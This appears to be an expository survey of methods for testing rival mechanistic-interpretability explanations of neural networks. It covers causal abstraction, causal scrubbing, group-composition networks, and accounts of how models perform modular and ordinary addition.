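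The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has at least one state that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.

Suppose the alignment describes each state of a layer by two labels, one for X + Y and one that identifies the input. Swapping the first label from 4 + 5 + 9 into 1 + 2 + 3 produces a combination of labels that no real input has. The alignment can map this combination to any unused state, including one that makes the network answer 12. Another alignment can do the same for Y + Z, using a state that leads to 15. Both hypotheses then score 100%, but the alignments perform the additions that the hypotheses attribute to the network.

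Sutter and colleagues showed that alignments this flexible can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models and a version of the Mary-and-John task in which a single variable records which name is repeated. A flexible non-linear alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA also exceeded 80% in a small random network for a different task, comparing pairs of vectors.

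Learned alignments can still fail. In the comparison task, the hypothesis that the network copies its first input to an intermediate variable had an IIA of around 50% with every type of alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the alignments they trained. In the name task, alignments fitted with one set of names did poorly on new names. Testing rival hypotheses on inputs with unfamiliar content is therefore a useful safeguard, although the theorem still allows a perfect alignment for any finite set of tests.

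Restricting alignments to rotations helps too. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the linear alignment's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task during training, while the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect from the start. They recommend linear alignments when there is reason to think that a network encodes the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, as it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. Some small networks trained for research do encode causal variables this way.

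Even linear alignments can be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear alignment can combine the neuron and the verb direction into one diagonal direction, so that a swap between subjects of different genders also moves the activations along the verb direction.

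For example, let the gender neuron be −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and let the verb direction be −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Replacing the first state's component along the 45° diagonal with the second's adds 2 to each coordinate, which gives (0, 1). The verb coordinate is now +1, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are", as if gender controlled the verb's number.

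In this example, an ordinary run would expose the false hypothesis, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. That check doesn't help when a false hypothesis also predicts the model's ordinary answers. Sutter and colleagues found such cases in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that predicting the model's behavior under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a hypothesis to be right. Two rivals with high scores in different subspaces may therefore both be right, or one may score high only because of an accident of the alignment.

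### Joining two hypotheses

Causal scrubbing can also test two hypotheses together. Chan and colleagues define the join of two hypotheses as the hypothesis that allows a swap only if both of them allow it. For example, if one hypothesis is that a part carries X + Y and the other is that it carries Y + Z, their join is that it may carry both sums.

Suppose the base is 1 + 2 + 3. The X + Y hypothesis allows the part to receive its activation from 2 + 1 + 9, because the first two numbers also add up to 3. The Y + Z hypothesis allows 8 + 1 + 4, because the last two numbers also add up to 5. The join allows 2 + 1 + 4, which meets both conditions. The right answer is always 6, and the network's answer depends on what the part carries:

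| What the part carries | Swap allowed by X + Y | Swap allowed by Y + Z | Swap allowed by the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Y + Z | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Both sums, used as (X + Y) + (Y + Z) − Y | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| X + Y + Z | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Comparing the join's score with the separate scores is more informative than the join's score alone, which passes in four of the five cases and so doesn't show which hypothesis is right. If a hypothesis has captured everything relevant, joining it with a rival doesn't change its score. If the network does much better under the join than under either hypothesis alone, each has left out something that the other includes. The real S-inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John task should produce this second pattern, since they transmit both the position and the identity of the repeated name.

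Researchers can also combine hypotheses in the opposite way, by making every swap that either one allows. This test is stricter because it requires both hypotheses to be true. It can be especially strict when both claim to describe everything that one part carries. For example, the X + Y hypothesis allows a swap from 1 + 2 + 3 to 2 + 1 + 9, and the Y + Z hypothesis then allows a swap to 5 + 2 + 8, since Y + Z is still 10. Each swap is supposed to be harmless, yet X + Y has changed from 3 to 7. Further swaps can reach any input, so if both hypotheses were true, the part could not affect the answer at all. If ablating the part does damage, at least one hypothesis must be false.

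### Letting an adversary choose the second hypothesis

In standard causal scrubbing, the experimenter chooses at random among the permitted swaps. But a true hypothesis should survive any set of them, so the experimenter could instead choose the set that does the most damage. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's designers, later said that this seems equivalent to letting an adversary pick a second hypothesis and then testing the join.

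The adversary can expose the kind of cancellation described in the previous section. In the XOR example, the network outputs the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it uses the second. The average error is 0.5 with or without the permitted swaps. The adversary could add the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. The join still allows swaps between 00 and 10, which raise the error on each from 0 to 0.5. But it forbids swaps between 01 and 11, which had lowered the error on each from 1 to 0.5. The average error therefore rises to 0.75, and the hypothesis fails.

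A reply to Shlegeris pointed out that an experimenter can lower accuracy more than any join can by always using the worst replacement. Suppose a hypothesis treats two inputs as equivalent at some part of the network. The part's activation on the first input leads to the right answer whichever input the network is processing, while its activation on the second leads to the wrong one. The network normally gets one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is still 50% on average with random swaps, and 50% if an adversary forbids swaps between the two inputs. It falls to 0% if the experimenter gives both inputs the second activation.

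Chan and colleagues propose a two-player game like this in the conclusion of their original write-up, with the critic from the neglected-inhibition example challenging whoever proposes a hypothesis. They hope it would let researchers trust explanations from automated searches, where no one can assume good faith.

Chan and colleagues' study of the bracket checker includes a case where an adversary would have been useful. The network's third head receives an input at every bracket, and each input is a sum of several terms. When all the terms for one bracket came from the same replacement sequence, loss recovered was 77%. Dividing them between two sequences raised it to 81%, and dividing them among four raised it to 84%, even though these hypotheses are more specific and should be harder to satisfy. Mixing terms from different sequences apparently diluted misleading signals, just as averaging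 independent measurements reduces noise. Chan and colleagues don't consider the improvement legitimate. The more specific hypotheses also allow all the terms to come from one sequence, so an adversary could choose that and bring the score back to 77%.

The game has a problem that matters especially for rival hypotheses. Causal scrubbing lets a researcher rewrite the network as an equivalent calculation, for example by splitting a head's output into a predicted value and a remainder. If two hypotheses depend on incompatible rewritings, no known method can join them. Chan and colleagues, who also suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, reported in 2022 that the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

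### A real contradiction in the bracket checker

The bracket study contains two contradictory hypotheses about the third head, which checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Both use the proportion of opening brackets between each position and the end of the sequence. In a balanced sequence, this proportion is never more than half. Under the plain version, the third head receives an error signal from every position where the proportion exceeds half.

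The adjusted version allows for a flaw in the earlier head that calculates the proportions. That head attends mainly to the brackets from the given position onwards, but also to some extent to those before it. In the sequence ")))(", for example, the plain proportion at the final bracket is 100%, so the plain version predicts a warning. If the earlier head gives 60% of its attention to the three closing brackets, the adjusted proportion is 40%, and the adjusted version predicts no warning. Moving the third head's input at this position into a balanced sequence should therefore make that head push the model away from the right answer under the plain version, but not under the adjusted one.

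Swapping the third head's output as a whole didn't distinguish the two versions, which had losses of 0.30 and 0.33. The versions disagree only on sequences with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which the counting heads usually detect anyway. When the inputs at different positions came from different sequences, the loss was 0.97 for the plain version and 0.68 for the adjusted one. The difference of 0.29 is more than three times its standard error of about 0.08, so the more detailed test clearly favours the adjusted version.

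### Two compatible claims with a large joint error

Chan and colleagues also tested a claim about the counting heads, separately and together with the adjusted claim about the third head. The claim is that the counting heads rely on the proportion of opening brackets in the whole sequence, which the same earlier head writes along one direction of the residual stream. These are the losses:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Standard error |
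|---|---|---|
| Shared starting hypothesis | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| With the claim about the counting heads | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| With the claim about the third head | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| With both claims | 1.22 | 0.07 |

Chan and colleagues call the result roughly additive because 0.53 and 0.68 add up to 1.21, but that sum counts the starting hypothesis's loss of 0.30 twice. The two claims add 0.23 and 0.38 to that loss, so additive errors would give 0.91. The actual loss is 0.31 higher. If the four measurements are independent, this excess has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is calculated like the interaction term for ablations, with the increase in loss as the measure of damage.

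The excess shows that the errors of the two claims don't affect the loss independently, but it doesn't show that the claims contradict each other. They describe inputs to different heads, and no single intervention tests one against the other. The claims use different proportions from the same earlier head, one plain and one adjusted, but these don't conflict. The counting heads read the proportion at the first bracket, where there are no earlier brackets to attend to, so the two values are identical there.

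The shape of the loss function could explain the excess. The loss on a balanced sequence is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the network favours "balanced". Suppose m starts at 2 and the swaps for each claim lower it by 2:

| Swaps | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.13 |
| For one claim | 0 | 0.69 |
| For both claims | −2 | 2.13 |

The effects on the margin are additive, but the loss rises by 0.57 for either claim alone and by 2.00 for both, an excess of 0.87 over the sum of the separate rises. Errors that push the same sequences towards the same wrong answer therefore produce an excess even when both claims are nearly right. The third head is prone to such errors because a misleading input at one position can be enough to make it favour "unbalanced". Comparing margins instead of losses for each sequence would show how much of the excess arises this way.

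### Three claims about induction heads

In Chan and colleagues' study of induction heads, a joint test showed almost no excess. They used a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match. A hypothesis about the head can therefore make three claims, one each about the information behind the query, the key and the value.

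In the initial hypothesis, queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and keys depend only on the token before. The researchers then revised it several times. They tested each claim separately and all three together, on text where induction is likely to help. Here, 0% is the loss when the model's two induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the loss of the intact model (0.160). The last two columns are predictions calculated from the separate scores, either by adding up the three shortfalls from 100% or by multiplying the three scores:

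| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three | Predicted by adding shortfalls | Predicted by multiplying scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 20% | 36% |
| Adds the average attention of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 59% | 63% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
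| Simplifies three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for some tokens to the key claim | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% | 88% |

In the third row, the claims lose 13, 9 and 3 points when tested separately, a total of 25, and 24 points when tested together, so there is no sign that their errors interact. For the initial hypothesis, however, the combined score is 15 points better than the sum of the separate losses predicts. This is the reverse of the bracket result, but it is not evidence that the three claims are right, because the query claim alone lost about half of the effect.

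Multiplying the separate scores predicts all six combined scores to within about a point and a half. This makes sense if each claim's swaps remove a fixed share of the signal the others leave. For example, if faulty queries halve the head's useful output, faulty values can damage only the remaining half. When every shortfall is small, multiplying the scores gives nearly the same answer as adding the shortfalls, which is why the later versions look additive.

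## Published disagreements about how a network computes

In 2023, two research teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and gave different accounts of how it works. The task was to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation. The 120 permutations of five items form a mathematical group called S5.

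The network has one hidden layer, takes two permutations and gives each of the 120 possible answers a logit. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second. The neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU). Each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that the network multiplies matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. To combine a and b, the network is supposed to do the following:

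1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix that undoes c, and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

The network they studied most closely used two representations. The sign representation records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

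*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the network sorts permutations into blocks. The permutations that leave the item in place 1 unmoved form a subgroup, which means that combining any two of them gives another. The cosets of this subgroup are five blocks of 24 permutations, one for each place that the item ending up in place 1 can come from.

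For example, a neuron can detect whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the item from place 5 to some place k, and the second moves an item from some place m to place 1. The combination moves the item from 5 to 1 only if k = m. Suppose places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron subtracts the value of k from the value of m. The difference is 0 only if the places match. ReLU turns negative differences into 0, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect those cases. When either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves an item from 5 to 1. There are 25 such pairs of starting and final places, enough to identify any permutation.

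Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the permutations of five items (S5) and 100 on the permutations of six. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of items it leaves in place, minus 1, so step 3 amounts to counting the items that ab and c send to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets can produce the same logits without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Ablating ρ(ab) doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because any network that gets the answer right must carry information that depends on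 ab.

The accounts do conflict over the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs almost exactly. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is just multiplication of 1s and −1s. But recovering a matrix doesn't show that the network multiplied two others to get it. The entries of ρ(ab) depend only on where ab sends each item, and coset neurons are supposed to provide that information.

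### Interventions that both accounts survive

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions. For instance, the account requires the numbers from the two permutations to cancel, so reversing the sign of one set of input weights should destroy performance, while reversing both should do no harm. The results were as predicted.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the answer is the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account cannot apply.

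| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5, from Stander and colleagues | Accuracy on addition modulo 53, from Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
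| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both tasks. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks that can't be using cosets also pass.

Stander and colleagues gave particular weight to the finding that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss on S5, which they thought the matrix account did not predict. The same change reduced the loss on addition modulo 53. Wu and colleagues explain the effect on S5 with the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The x/2 parts cancel when the network sums its neurons, so using |x| roughly doubles the useful signal.

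### An account that contains both

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both earlier groups had missed. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, just as the permutations rearrange five items. (For three items, the vectors would point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.) Wu and colleagues call such a collection a ρ-set. Each neuron uses two of its vectors, b and b′, together with a direction a that all neurons in the circuit share. When the network combines x and y, the neuron's input is, up to scaling,

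bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′

Each term is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues described. Each term also has only five possible values, because the matrix only turns the five vectors into one another. It is therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Measuring the five vectors along a suitable direction a gives the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has both properties exactly when it has this form, so both earlier descriptions of single neurons are correct.

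Their account adds an explanation of how the neurons work together. The circuit covers all 25 pairs of vectors with equal total weight. For a candidate answer z, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves every item in place only if z is right. If v(k) is the value of place k, adding up the neurons gives

score of z = constant − sum over k of max(0, v(g(k)) − v(k))

The right answer loses nothing. A candidate loses 2 points if g swaps the places with values 4 and 2, and 8 points if g swaps those with values 4 and −4. Both candidates have the same trace, since each swap leaves three items in place. The detailed pattern of logits can therefore distinguish this circuit from one that computes traces exactly. Some of the 15% of variance that the traces left unexplained may come from this pattern, although Chughtai and colleagues found that removing it did not affect the loss.

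The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. It proves that training drives each neuron in a similar network to a single representation, and that the matrix of coefficients behind each set of weights has rank one, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The network in the proof squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, and it trains on every pair of inputs. The theorem does not imply that neurons are constant on cosets, so that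 part of the account still rests on measurements.

### Proofs of accuracy as a test

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by how well they help prove that a network is accurate, using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than running the network on every input.

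For S5, the verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. For each pair of permutations, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must get these right.

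Under the ρ-set account, the margin is the same for every input, so a single run of the idealised network is enough for step 2. Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not given |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | Not given |

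The average guarantee of 50.4% comes almost entirely from the 55 networks that fit the account (0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4%), so the other 45 have guarantees of about zero. In those 45, the direction a varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. All 100 fitted the earlier observations about representations and cosets, so this gap in understanding would have been easy to miss without the failed proofs.

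The 0% for the coset account does not show that the account is false, because it does not specify how large the weights are or how neurons combine, and the verifier has to assume the worst about anything unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They report no guarantee based on the matrix account alone, which does not explain how ReLU carries out the multiplication.

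A good guarantee is thus strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor one is only weak evidence against it. The interventions in the previous table were better at refuting an explanation than supporting one, so the two kinds of test complement each other. Proofs are much harder to obtain for larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes this mainly to small errors with no discernible structure, which compound because the proof must allow for the worst case of each.

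### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that only add numbers modulo n. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe the two main accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In both, the network first places the numbers around a circle, like minutes on a clock face. It then adds the two numbers' angles in the "Clock" account, or takes the midpoint between their positions in the "Pizza" account.

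The Clock and Pizza accounts differ measurably when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a circle of 60 numbers, 10 and 40 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which carries no information about the sum. The Clock still gives 50, but a Pizza network needs several circles with the numbers arranged differently, so that no pair is opposite on all of them.

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer where many such sets intersect. They prove that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the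 shapes formed by whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the designs associated with Clock and Pizza do not lead to different algorithms.

The first argument does not remove the disagreement about angles and midpoints, because two procedures can share an outline but differ in a step. The second argument challenges that disagreement directly, because it concerns the representations that trained networks form. If the networks once classed as Clocks also lose their signal when the two numbers are opposite, the distinction misdescribed those networks, even though the two procedures differ in principle.

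### Addition in language models

Two accounts of ordinary addition in large language models seem to conflict even more directly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Each heuristic is a simple rule implemented by one or more MLP neurons. For example, when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, one neuron fires and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as being even. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them raise the logit of the right number.

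In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough for high faithfulness. An automated procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a heuristic, counting a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicts. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points and had less effect on other prompts.

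In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that the models do use an algorithm, a form of the Clock. They found that a model represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers, for instance, encodes the last digit. They propose that the model adds a and b by combining their helices into the helix for a + b and then reading off the answer.

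"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix when it adds. It ran the model on a sum with one number changed, and replaced the model's internal state for that number with a helix fitted to the state for the original number. This raised the logit of the original sum's answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original state itself, 6.13 for a general-purpose compression of that state and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses in addition.

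The two studies overlap only in part:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models in both | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B |
| Other models | Llama3-8B and 70B | Llama3.1-8B |
| Main model | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Problems | All four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in the main model | Mainly addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Main focus | What single neurons respond to | How the model represents numbers |

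The claims about addition in GPT-J are close enough to compare, and most are compatible. A neuron that reads the helix's period-2 circle will respond to even numbers, and one that reads its line or period-100 circle can respond to a range of numbers. Many heuristics could therefore come from individual neurons reading a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier findings about periodic features are significant but consider them incomplete.

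The real disagreement is about how the model gets from the two operands to their sum. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this step to the MLPs in layers 14 to 18. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate the calculation. A large set of neurons that follow simple rules could build the helix for the sum piece by piece. In that case, both accounts would be right about the parts they describe, and whether to call this "an algorithm" would be mostly a question of wording.

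The models' mistakes don't show which account is right, because a Clock with inaccurate angles would make mistakes too. GPT-J got 80.5% of the additions right, and Nikankin and colleagues contrast such imperfect performance with the reliability of a genuine algorithm.

A fair test would score both accounts on the same neurons in layers 14 to 18 and on the same sums. An experimenter could replace each neuron's activation first with the value a helix fit predicts, and then with one of two averages, depending on whether the neuron's rule applies. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for each neuron's input has 27 adjustable numbers, so the test should use different sums for fitting and scoring. When the top neurons were replaced by such fits and all others were ablated, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. This shows that the fits are good, but it doesn't establish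 that rules would do worse.

An experimenter could also replace the helix for a + b after layer 18 with the helix for a different sum. If the later neurons read the sum from the helix, the model should output the new sum. If they apply their rules to the original operands, they should still support the old one. This would test the second half of the Clock account, but not how layers 14 to 18 build the helix.

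### When several explanations fit

More experiments may not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could check every candidate explanation.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tests two ways of explaining a network and finds more than one explanation in every case tested. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with candidate algorithms and look for them in the network. Several algorithms could match the same network under interventions, and one algorithm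 could match different subspaces.

These results may overstate some of the ambiguity in larger tasks. A function of two bits has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit all of them by luck. A network with 15 removable parts has 32,768 possible circuits, and if each gave random answers, about 2,048 would get all four inputs right. The S5 task has 14,400 pairs of permutations and 120 possible answers to each, so a wrong explanation couldn't realistically fit all of them by luck. But larger networks also have far more possible circuits and more room for redundant pathways.

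Experiments can remove some kinds of ambiguity but not others:

| Source of the ambiguity | Can further interventions remove it? |
|---|---|
| Too few inputs, or swaps for which the rivals predict the same answer | Yes, if inputs exist on which the predictions differ |
| Two circuits work in isolation, but the intact network uses only one | Yes, by measuring both circuits' activity in the intact network |
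| Two redundant pathways are both active | They can show that both exist, but there is no single right circuit to find |
| Each algorithm fits its own subspace | Sometimes, by testing both algorithms on the same subspace |
| An alignment flexible enough to fit any algorithm | No, unless researchers restrict the alignments they allow |
| Two descriptions make the same prediction for every possible intervention | No |

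The last case is easy to construct. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two bits is 1, and a hidden neuron has the value 0, 1 or 2. We could describe the neuron as counting the 1s, or as recording two facts, whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are. Each value of the count corresponds to one combination of the two facts, so both descriptions predict the same result for every swap between real inputs. Setting the neuron to 3 would not distinguish them, because neither description covers that value.

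Wu and colleagues' account of S5 has the same kind of ambiguity. One can describe a neuron's input as the position of a vector in a ρ-set or as the place an item moves to. Both descriptions refer to the same five values, so no intervention on the network could distinguish them. The earlier dispute was different because claims about matrix multiplication and cosets can have different consequences for the weights.

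Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Simplicity is one possible criterion, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes proofs of accuracy as a way to measure both simplicity and accuracy. Simplicity could be a reason to prefer one of two equivalent descriptions, for example because it leads to a shorter proof, but that would make the description more convenient, not more likely to be true.
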